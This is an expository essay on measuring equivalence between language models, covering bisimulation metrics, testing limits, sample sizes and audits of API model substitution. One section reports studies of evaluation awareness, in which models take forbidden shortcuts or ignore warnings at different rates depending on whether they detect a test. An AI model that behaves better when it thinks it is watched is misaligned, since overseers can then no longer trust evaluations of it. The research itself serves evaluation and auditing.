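Approximate bisimulation lets engineers replace a complicated model with a simpler one and know how large the resulting error can be. Bian and Abate test this on a weather model for a resort, where the chance of rain depends on humidity. They divide humidity into 1,000 levels and calculate the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The simplified model gives 0.3654, with a stated margin of 0.003, and the exact answer is 0.3658.

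### Distances that take account of consequences

Total variation gives a changed comma the same weight as a changed diagnosis. A bisimulation metric weighs differences by a reward, a number that scores what happens at each step. Josée Desharnais and colleagues developed related metrics in 1999 to verify systems without rewards, and Ferns and colleagues adapted them to decision problems. To compare two chatbots with a bisimulation metric, one can put all their states into one collection, treat the user's inputs as the available actions, and measure the distance between the two start states.

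Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come. With the weights that Ferns and colleagues suggest, the distance is

d(s, t) = max [(1 − γ) |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W(a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a. W(a) measures how far apart the next states are. Think of each state's next-step probabilities as piles of sand. W(a) is the lowest cost of rearranging the piles for s into those for t, when moving an amount p from state u to state v costs p × d(u, v).

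The definition is recursive, since the effort of moving probability from one state to another depends on the distance being defined. To calculate it, a computer starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. After n rounds the error is at most γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. In the limit, two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and a customer's problem ends up either solved, which earns 1 point at every later step, or stuck, which earns nothing. The distance d between "solved" and "stuck" satisfies d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d, so d = 1. Two start states earn nothing and lead to "solved" with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51. Turning the first set of probabilities into the second requires moving 0.01 from "stuck" to "solved", so the start states are 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009 apart.

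This distance limits how much the user can gain or lose. The value V of a state is the average total of discounted rewards from that state onwards, when whoever chooses the actions always chooses the best one. Ferns and colleagues prove that

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t)/(1 − γ).

In the example, the values of the start states are 4.50 and 4.59. They differ by 0.09, exactly the limit.

The formula takes the maximum over actions, so at each step it uses the input that reveals the largest difference, even if no user would send it. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls this pessimistic. In one of his examples, two states are equally valuable, but the best action is *a* in one and *b* in the other. The metric sets the distance between them equal to their full value, because it compares each action only with the same action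 in the other state.

Castro's on-policy version fixes a rule π for choosing actions and uses the average rewards and next-state probabilities under that rule:

dπ(s, t) = |rπ(s) − rπ(t)| + γ Wπ.

He proves that the values of two states under π differ by at most the on-policy distance dπ. For a chatbot, π describes how a certain kind of user chooses inputs, so this distance corresponds to comparing two chatbots on a stated prompt distribution. It does not cover users who choose inputs differently.

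Discounting keeps these distances finite, but it also gives late differences little weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for only 0.00004 of an immediate one. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) removes the discount by defining the distance through a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there, and a matcher answers with the action in the other state that best imitates it. The challenger scores the difference in reward, and the game continues from the next pair of states. The distance is the total score when both play optimally. It can be infinite, for example when one state earns 0.50 at every step and the other earns 0.51.

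### Rare and very costly differences

A small total variation distance limits how often two systems differ, but not how much harm a difference can do. Suppose a bank replaces its assistant with one that behaves identically, except that in one conversation in 10,000 it sends £10 million to a fraudster. The distance between the two assistants is 0.0001. If a conversation is equally likely to come from either one, the best guess at which produced it is right 50.005% of the time. Yet the new assistant loses the bank an average of £1,000 per conversation.

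If a conversation costs between 0 and C, the average costs of two systems at distance d differ by at most d × C. Whether a distance is small therefore depends on the cost of the worst possible outcome. It also depends on the number of conversations. Over 10,000 conversations, the chance of at least one fraudulent transfer is about 0.63.

A bisimulation metric reflects such a loss if the tester includes it in the reward. But the scale from 0 to 1 then has to cover a range of £10 million, so an everyday error that costs £10 changes the reward by one millionth. A tester who cares about both kinds of error needs a separate measure for each.

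### What a computer can work out from full descriptions

Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, show that a computer given every state and probability of two labelled Markov chains can decide in polynomial time whether their distance is 1, just as it can check trace equivalence. This distance is defined over endless transcripts, and a distance of 1 means that an observer who sees the whole transcript can tell which system produced it, except in cases of probability zero. The models with word probabilities of 0.5 and 0.501 have distance 1 because the proportions of words in an endless transcript are enough to identify the model.

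Distances between 0 and 1 are harder to compute. In one of Chen and Kiefer's examples, at each step a chain writes "a" with probability ½, writes "b" with probability ¼, or stops with probability ¼. A second chain has the probabilities of "a" and "b" swapped. The distance between them is √2/4, or about 0.354, which no fraction expresses exactly. A computer can still approximate any such distance by calculating lower and upper limits from longer and longer beginnings of the transcripts. The lower limit is the distance already visible in those beginnings. The upper limit depends on how much probability has reached states from which the two chains behave identically for ever.

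Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, proves that no algorithm can decide for every pair of chains whether their distance is greater than a given number. This is consistent with the approximation method, because if the distance exactly equals the number, the two limits keep getting closer to it without ever settling the question. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm can decide if the distance is at least a given number.

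Kiefer also shows that even approximating the total variation distance is #P-hard when the required precision is part of the input. This makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to certain puzzles, for which no one knows a fast method. A bisimulation metric can be used instead, because a computer can calculate it in polynomial time and it is never smaller than the total variation distance. But it may be much larger, as it is for the two chat programs.

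Even exact equivalence can be impossible to decide for neural networks. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, study recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and use a fixed-length list of numbers as their memory. With unlimited precision, these numbers can hold the entire memory of any computer program. For any program, Chen and colleagues build a network that simulates it and, at each step, writes "a" or stops, with probability ½ each. If the program finishes, the probability of stopping rises to 0.73 at that step. The network is therefore equivalent to one that always uses ½ if and only if the program never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so none can decide equivalence for all such networks.

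This result does not apply to deployed language models, because they store numbers at finite precision, have a finite vocabulary and process a limited amount of text at once. A computer could in principle compare two of them on every possible text, but there are too many texts to do this in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. The polynomial-time check for Markov chains is impractical for the same reason.

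Some comparisons are hard even at finite precision. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) compare a recurrent network with a probabilistic automaton, a simple machine with finitely many states. They ask whether the two give any text up to a given length probabilities that differ by more than a given amount. This problem is NP-hard, even when each weight can be stored in two bits. A fast method for solving it would therefore also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method has been found in decades.

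These results concern methods that must work for every pair of systems. A particular pair may be easy to compare, for example if comparing their files shows that the weights, software and settings are identical.

For small networks, a formal equivalence checker can sometimes prove agreement on every input in a stated range. Many networks are built from units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. For each combination of units that receive negative numbers, the network reduces to linear formulas, which the checker can compare case by case. The two toy networks described earlier have two cases. Both networks return 6x when the input x is positive and 0 when it is not, so they agree on infinitely many inputs.

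Each further unit can double the number of cases, so 60 units allow up to about 10¹⁸. Checkers rule out many of these by showing that some units never receive a negative number, or never a positive one, within the stated range. Language models have far more units. They also multiply internal values together and apply softmax, so their formulas remain nonlinear even after the signs are fixed.

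## What can a finite sample of transcripts establish?

The exact methods described so far require complete descriptions of both systems, but a customer or auditor usually has only a finite set of transcripts. Such a sample can refute the claim that two systems are equivalent, at an error rate the tester chooses beforehand. It cannot prove exact equivalence, just as five heads in ten tosses cannot prove a coin fair. More tosses only narrow the range of possible biases. With a million tosses of a fair coin, we can usually estimate its probability of heads to within 0.001, which rules out 0.51 but not 0.5001.

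### Which claims a test can settle

In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) work out which claims about a system black-box tests can refute or verify. They distinguish obligations from prohibitions. An obligation requires that a system be able to do something, such as reply in Welsh, so adding behaviours can never violate it. Removing behaviours can never violate a prohibition, which rules something out, such as revealing a stranger's file. A test shows some of the things a system does, but from this alone the tester cannot infer that the system never does anything else.

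Tests can refute only prohibitions, which are requirements that a system breaking them would still break if it had more behaviours. This is because any system with all the same behaviours and a few more could have produced the same transcript, so a transcript that proves a violation must prove it for both systems. By the same reasoning, tests can verify only obligations, which are requirements that a system meeting them would still meet if it had more behaviours. For example, one Welsh reply proves that a chatbot can write Welsh, but a thousand English replies do not prove that it cannot, and a thousand harmless replies do not prove that it never reveals a file.

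The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. His reason was that programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. Torabi Dashti and Basin show that this limit would remain even with infinitely many tests, because a system that can give different replies to the same input may have behaviours on that input that it has not yet shown.

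The claim that a new system can produce exactly the same replies as an old one has two parts. The new system must be able to give every reply the old one can, and it must not be able to give any others. Testers can refute the claim by observing a reply that the old system could never give. They can't refute it by pointing to a missing reply, because that reply might come next time, and no set of transcripts can verify the whole claim. Because transcripts end, testers also can't refute the claim that a silent assistant eventually answers, however long they wait.

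Testers often get around these limits by assuming that a system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. One wrong answer then shows that the system will never answer that input correctly. Torabi Dashti and Basin contrast a coffee machine, which is broken if it takes a coin and delivers no coffee, with a slot machine, which may be working perfectly when it pays nothing. But tests cannot verify determinism, because it is a prohibition on giving a second, different answer to the same input. In the Thinking Machines experiment at temperature 0, someone who sent the prompt ten times would have had a 92% chance of seeing Feynman's birthplace worded the same way in every reply.

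Two language models can usually produce the same replies, but they differ in how often they produce them. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so two models with the same vocabulary can both produce any text unless the software discards improbable tokens. A single transcript therefore can't strictly refute equivalence, but a large sample can provide very strong evidence against it. Torabi Dashti and Basin's theory doesn't cover probabilistic guarantees, which require statistics.

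### What runs reveal about unknown Markov chains

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, ask which distances a tester can estimate from runs alone. The tester can collect as many runs as they like, of any length, and knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. The estimation procedure must stop with probability 1 and give an interval that contains the true distance with a stated confidence.

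No such procedure exists for the total variation distance over endless transcripts. To prove this, Daca and colleagues use a chain that writes "a" or "b" with equal probability at each step, and another that writes "b" with probability 0.5 + τ. The distance between them is 0 if τ is zero, but 1 if τ is even slightly above zero, as it was for the two models described earlier with slightly different word probabilities. Any procedure that gives an interval narrower than 1 must therefore distinguish τ = 0 from τ > 0.

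Suppose a procedure always stops within 1,000 steps and correctly returns a distance of 0 in 95% of runs when τ is zero. If τ is instead 0.001, the two chains are only about 0.025 apart over 1,000 steps, so the procedure will still return 0 at least 92% of the time, although the true distance is 1. A procedure that uses more steps fails in the same way for a smaller τ. A procedure with no fixed limit still stops by some particular step in most runs, and Daca and colleagues choose τ small enough for that number of steps.

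A tester can estimate a different quantity, the finite-trace distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two chains give to any one finite transcript. In the example it is about τ, so it rises smoothly from zero instead of jumping to 1. Long transcripts matter little to it, because each random choice along the way makes a particular transcript less probable. The exception is a chain that has reached a point from which it makes no more random choices, and the tester can predict how such a transcript continues. If each chain has at most n states and no nonzero transition probability below m, it is enough to compare transcripts of up to

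k = n² ⌈ln ε / ln(1 − m^(n²))⌉ + 2n

symbols to get within ε of the finite-trace distance, where the brackets mean rounding up. For chains with two states, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 184,204 symbols. The formula covers the worst case, and Daca and colleagues leave the search for practical algorithms to future work.

The finite-trace distance can also be small when two systems are easy to tell apart. Suppose one chatbot opens with one of 1,000 formal greetings at random, another opens with one of 1,000 casual greetings at random, and each greeting counts as a single symbol. One greeting is enough to identify the chatbot, so the total variation distance is 1. But the probability of any given greeting differs by only 0.001 between the two chatbots, so the finite-trace distance is 0.001.

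### No disagreement in 300 prompts

A tester can establish more by asking how often two systems disagree instead of whether they ever do. Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently from a stated prompt distribution and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

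p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Prompts without a disagreement | Upper limit on the disagreement rate | Disagreements this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

"95% confidence" describes the method. If the true disagreement rate is above the limit, a test of this size has less than a 5% chance of finding no disagreements. A single disagreement in 300 prompts would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

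The prompts have to be independent draws. If a tester writes 30 questions and rephrases each one ten times, the 300 prompts may contain little more information than the original 30, for which the limit is 9.5%. The calculation also fails if a developer finds disagreements, repairs the model and then reports no disagreements on the same prompts. The repairs may work only for those prompts, so the developer needs a new sample.

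### What counts as a disagreement

When a system's replies vary randomly, the tester needs a rule for deciding when two replies disagree. Comparing exact words is useless at ordinary temperatures, because a model seldom gives the same long reply twice. Verdicts such as "refused" and "complied" can also vary between replies from the same model. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two of its replies to that request will have different verdicts half the time.

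Suppose the old model refuses a request with probability p and the new one with probability q. One reply from each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is ½, this equals ½ whatever q is, so the disagreement rate reveals nothing about the new model. Two replies from the old model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from the new model with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two rates from the rate between the models leaves

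p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

The excess disagreement is zero only if the models refuse equally often. If their refusal rates are p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the models disagree with each other 50% of the time and with themselves 50% and 48% of the time, which averages 49%. The excess is therefore 1 percentage point, or 0.1². Some auditors use kernel tests, which extend this subtraction from yes-or-no verdicts to degrees of similarity between texts.

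Researchers studying online advertising faced the same difficulty earlier. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) prove that no black-box method can soundly detect whether a website uses a given piece of information about its visitors, so they turn to statistical experiments. They describe a study in which Guha and colleagues visited Google's services twice with one user profile and once with another. The difference between the two identical visits showed how much the advertisements varied by chance, and Guha and colleagues attributed a difference to the profile only if it exceeded this baseline. For a yes-or-no verdict, a baseline from one system alone can mislead. In the refusal example, two replies from the old model disagree exactly as often as a reply from the old model and one from the new, so the tester needs repeated replies from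 both models.

The limit of 3/n is most useful for kinds of disagreement that equivalent models would not produce by chance. On arithmetic questions, for instance, both models may always reach the same final answer, even if they word it differently. The limit then applies to the overall rate of disagreement across random draws of both prompts and replies. If a test uses each prompt only once, a rate of 0.1% could mean either that one prompt in 1,000 always causes a disagreement or that every prompt causes one in 1,000 attempts on average.

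The limit also depends on how many disagreements the human or automated judge misses. If an automated judge detects only half of all disagreements and finds none in 300 prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 2%, rather than 1%.

### Comparing whole distributions

A tester might hope to avoid choosing a rule by comparing the full distributions of replies. In *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2014), Chan, Diakonikolas, Valiant and Valiant establish how many samples this takes. Their test must accept with probability at least ⅔ when two distributions over n outcomes are equal, and reject with probability at least ⅔ when they are at least ε apart. In the worst case, the number of samples it needs is proportional to the larger of

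n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2)/ε².

No test can do better by more than a constant factor unless the tester knows something about the distributions.

To see why the number of possible replies matters, suppose each system picks uniformly from half of them, and the two halves are either identical or have nothing in common. We can't tell these cases apart from samples until some reply appears twice. Repeats are rare when there are many possible replies, and they can be misleading when they come from common replies that both systems share.

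Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are 128,256¹⁰, or about 10⁵¹, possible ten-token sequences. The table leaves out the constant factor and uses ε = 0.1.

| What the tester compares | Possible outcomes | Order of samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply is a refusal | 2 | 140 |
| The first token | 128,256 | 55,000 |
| The first two tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 140 million |
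| The first ten tokens | 1.2 × 10⁵¹ | 2 × 10³⁵ |

A service that had produced a billion replies every second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. An assumption-free comparison of just ten tokens is therefore infeasible, even for a single prompt.

### Assumptions that make testing possible

Most strings of tokens are gibberish that neither model would write, so real language models are not worst cases. To take advantage of this, a tester must assume something about the systems or accept a narrower comparison.

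One possible assumption is a limit on the number of states. If two chains have n states between them, agreement on all traces of up to n − 1 labels proves trace equivalence, as described earlier, if the tester knows the traces' probabilities exactly. Daca and colleagues point out that rounding estimates can give the exact values when the probabilities have limited precision. If a coin's probability of heads must be a whole number of percentage points, about 38,000 tosses are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. If it could be any multiple of one ten-millionth, the same method would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ tosses.

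Engineers who test network software learn models with limited numbers of states, but they treat the results with caution. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) write that no one can be sure a learned model is correct without assuming a limit on the number of states, an assumption they call strong and typically unrealistic. Their program sends inputs to a system, builds a provisional diagram of its states, and looks for a path in the diagram that breaks the specification. It then tries that path on the real system. If the system behaves as the diagram predicts, the program has found a bug; otherwise, it corrects the diagram. Pellen and colleagues simulated 77 deterministic systems, using models that earlier researchers had learned from real protocol software and controllers. Where the program could learn the complete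 diagram, it found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed by a method that finishes the diagram before checking it, so refuting a claim about a system can take far fewer queries than learning the system.

A tester can also choose a limited set of features in advance, such as refusal, length and language. For each yes-or-no feature, the tester only has to compare how often the two models' outputs have it. Daca and colleagues prove a general result of this type. A tester cannot estimate the total variation distance, but can estimate the largest difference over all properties that an automaton with at most k states can recognise. This approach misses differences in other features. Testing many features also produces false alarms. If two models are equivalent, 20 independent tests with a false-alarm rate of 5% each will report at least one difference 64% of the time. Dividing the 5% among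 the tests keeps the overall rate below 5%, but each test then needs more data.

Access to probabilities helps even more. Suppose the tester can find out the probabilities P(w) and Q(w) that two systems give to any transcript w. The total variation distance is then equal to the average, over transcripts written by P, of

max(0, 1 − Q(w)/P(w)).

Each transcript's value lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, about 740 transcripts are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, regardless of vocabulary size or reply length. If the prompts are also drawn from a stated distribution, the same 740 transcripts give the average distance over that distribution. The calculation requires both models, so a developer who has them can do it, but a customer who sees only text cannot.

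### Inputs that the test leaves out

All these results apply to prompts drawn as the test drew them, but people may use the system differently. Let t(x) be the probability of input x in the test, u(x) its probability in use, and r(x) the probability that the systems disagree on it. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in the test, then

Σ u(x) r(x) ≤ c Σ t(x) r(x),

so the disagreement rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test.

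For example, suppose medical questions make up 1% of a test but 20% of real use, and no other type of question is more common in use than in the test. Then c is 20. If the systems agree on all 3,000 test prompts, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is 0.1% in the test but 2% in use. The limit is higher in use because the test contained only about 30 medical questions, so the systems could still disagree on up to 9.5% of medical questions, or 1.9% of all conversations in use.

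Sorting inputs into types also assumes that the medical questions in the test resemble those that users ask. If the test contains textbook questions and users describe their own symptoms, both would be labelled "medical" despite the difference. Torabi Dashti and Basin note that testers often generalise from a few inputs to a large group by assuming that the system treats the whole group uniformly.

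No value of c is large enough for a type of input that occurs in use but never in the test. The tester can still limit the disagreement rate in use if they know how common such inputs are. For example, if these inputs make up 5% of use, and c is at most 1 for all others, the rate in use is at most the tested rate plus five percentage points. Without any limit on how far use departs from the test, the tester can conclude nothing from the test about the rate in use. Someone who controls a model's training can also make it behave differently on inputs so rare that finding the difference by querying is infeasible.

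### Models that recognise tests

A language model may respond to signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If every test prompt contains such signs and real prompts do not, the test never samples prompts like the real ones. The test can then make the model look better or worse than it is in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

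In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two successive Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line reduced the rate of shortcuts from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. The gap between the models was 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and tested only this one change to the prompt because such measurements are expensive.

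OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

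A model's guess about the purpose of the test seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material and that it should therefore ignore the warnings. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real sessions only approximately, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

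Other studies look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of six models. At the best layer in every model, the probe rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two sets of prompts, but not that they treat it as a sign of being tested, since the prompts may also differ in style or subject.

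Researchers disagree about which models are most likely to recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that recognition increases with each generation of its models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that recognition depends mainly on instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) and not on size.

There is also evidence that recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on it. It cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's stated awareness had limited effect on its behaviour. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model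 and the task, so a tester cannot assume it is negligible for a new pair of models.

A tester also cannot rule out that a model knows it is being tested just because the model does not mention it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new language model, compares how often the model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. A higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they look artificial, but the report warns that a model's failure to mention testing is not evidence that it is unaware of it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report similarly acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

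### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can draw test prompts from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this before releasing a model. Engineers take recent conversations, remove identifying information and delete the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and automated graders check it for unwanted behaviour. The company uses the proportion of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and can later check the forecast against the actual rate.

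OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across versions of its GPT-5 series. It recorded its predictions for 20 types of unwanted behaviour in advance for GPT-5.4, but made them retrospectively for earlier versions. The median error across all these predictions was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, the forecast would typically have been about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. When a behaviour's rate changed substantially between models, the replay predicted the new rate better than either OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts or the assumption that the rate would stay the same.

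The models also rarely recognised the replays as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. But it gave that label to nearly all tasks in traditional, mostly synthetic test sets.

OpenAI also replayed a model's traffic to that same model. This serves the same purpose as Guha and colleagues' repeated visits, because any difference must come from chance or from the replay itself. This test showed that much of the error, including most of the largest errors, came from inaccuracies in the replay rather than changes in what users asked. A web search, for example, may return different results when replayed.

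For coding agents, OpenAI used a second language model to imitate the replies of software tools. At first, a classifier that compared simulated and real sessions mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the second model access to the original files and a record of past tool replies, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the sessions were indistinguishable. According to Infobae, OpenAI later warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool replies can still reveal to the model being tested that it is in a replay.

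Testing on replayed traffic is limited by sample size, like any other test. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The company therefore continues to use prompts designed to provoke rare and serious failures.

In the replay, the new model also adds just one reply to a conversation that the old model helped write. The replay may therefore miss differences that would build up over several of the new model's replies, although OpenAI's preliminary experiments with longer replays did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Users may also change what they ask once the new model is available, and the old traffic cannot show how.

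Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations could take their place. OpenAI tested 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the company's own recent traffic. An auditor could therefore use public conversations to look for large differences between two models, but not to reliably detect a 50% change in a rare behaviour.

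## How do auditors check which model an API is serving?

Companies usually sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive replies. An auditor who doubts that an API serves the advertised model can compare its replies with those of a trusted reference. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem, in which the task is to decide whether two distributions, P and Q, differ, using a sample from each.

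If the developer has published the model's weights, the auditor can run a reference copy. For a closed model, the reference must come from the developer's own service. An auditor can also compare an API's current replies with ones saved earlier, but this only shows whether the service has changed. Detecting every possible difference between two distributions of long texts would take impractically many samples, as the worst-case sample sizes showed, so each practical test checks for a particular kind of difference.

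### The maximum mean discrepancy test

The test that Gao and colleagues used in 2024 is one of the kernel tests mentioned earlier, which check whether replies from two systems resemble each other as closely as replies from the same system do. The auditor first chooses a kernel, a function k that takes two replies and returns a higher number the more similar they are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then

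MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)],

where E means the average, y and y′ are independent replies from P, and z and z′ are independent replies from Q. With several prompts, the test compares only replies to the same prompt and averages over the prompts.

Suppose every reply is a single word, "yes" or "no", and the kernel is 1 if two replies match and 0 otherwise. One model says "yes" 70% of the time and the other 50%. Two replies from the first model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from the second with probability 0.50. A reply from the first model matches a reply from the second with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The discrepancy is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if both models said "yes" equally often.

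An auditor has to estimate the discrepancy from samples, and chance alone will usually make the estimate differ from zero. The permutation procedure shows how large such chance differences tend to be:

1. Calculate the discrepancy between the two samples.
2. Pool all the replies, shuffle them and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the discrepancy between these groups, and repeat the shuffling many times.
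4. Find the proportion of shuffles that gave a discrepancy at least as large as the original one. This proportion is the p-value.

If the two models are the same, randomly shuffling which replies are attributed to which model should produce gaps similar to the original one. The auditor reports a difference if the p-value, the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the original, is below the significance level. For example, if the first model says "yes" in 63 of 90 replies and the second in 45 of 90, only about 1% of shuffles give a gap that large. At a significance level of 5%, a test with about 90 replies from each model has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

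Long replies almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The cat ran off" agree at two of four positions if each word is one token. This kernel needs far fewer samples than exact matching, but it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model writes "red red" or "blue blue", each half the time, and another picks "red" or "blue" independently and with equal probability for each of two words, the Hamming discrepancy between them is zero, although the second model writes "red blue" a quarter of the time and the first never does.

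### What the test found in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They asked each model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and collected an average of ten 50-token replies per prompt. Ten replies to one prompt provide little evidence, but combining replies across all 25 prompts provides more. If every prompt had the 70–50 split in the example, ten replies to each would give the test a power of roughly 75%.

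The reference models stored each weight in 32 bits. Some of the altered versions were quantized, meaning they stored weights in fewer bits. Others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4%, but it varied widely between models. The test always detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 70B, but detected the 8-bit version of the smaller Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more than its false-alarm rate of about 5%. It was also weak at detecting 16-bit weights (fp16), and more samples improved its power only slowly. Replacing a model with a different one was much easier to detect. Even in a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens, it sometimes missed swaps between Llama models but caught all the others.

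When Gao and colleagues audited commercial services, they accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as the genuine model and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's, but none of Together AI's did. Liang co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose. They also say that no provider learned of the results before publication.

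On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the reference, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference's, but a lower temperature would also produce that, so the distance does not show that Perplexity was serving a different model.

### Ranking each reply

The MMD test needs several replies to the same prompt, so a dishonest provider could watch for repeated prompts and send them to the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the API. Its prompts come from WildChat, so they look like ordinary traffic.

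For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the API and generates 100 more from a local copy of the claimed model. The auditor then uses the copy to score all 101 replies by how unexpected their tokens are. A token has rank 1 if the copy gave it the highest probability at that point, rank 2 if it had the second highest, and so on. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the API's reply scores higher than 83 of the local replies, its position is 0.83. The software breaks ties at random.

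If the API serves the same model with the same settings, its reply is another draw from the same distribution, so the reply's position is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model tends to choose tokens that the local copy ranks low, which pushes the positions towards 1, while a lower temperature pushes them towards 0. After 100 prompts, the auditor uses the Cramér–von Mises test to measure how far the positions depart from an even spread.

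Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test and the MMD test using 100 API requests for each, and averaged their power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, and the MMD test between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither test averaged more than 0.16 on any 8-bit version. The rank test reduces each reply to one score, so it cannot detect a substitute whose scores have the same distribution as the original model's.

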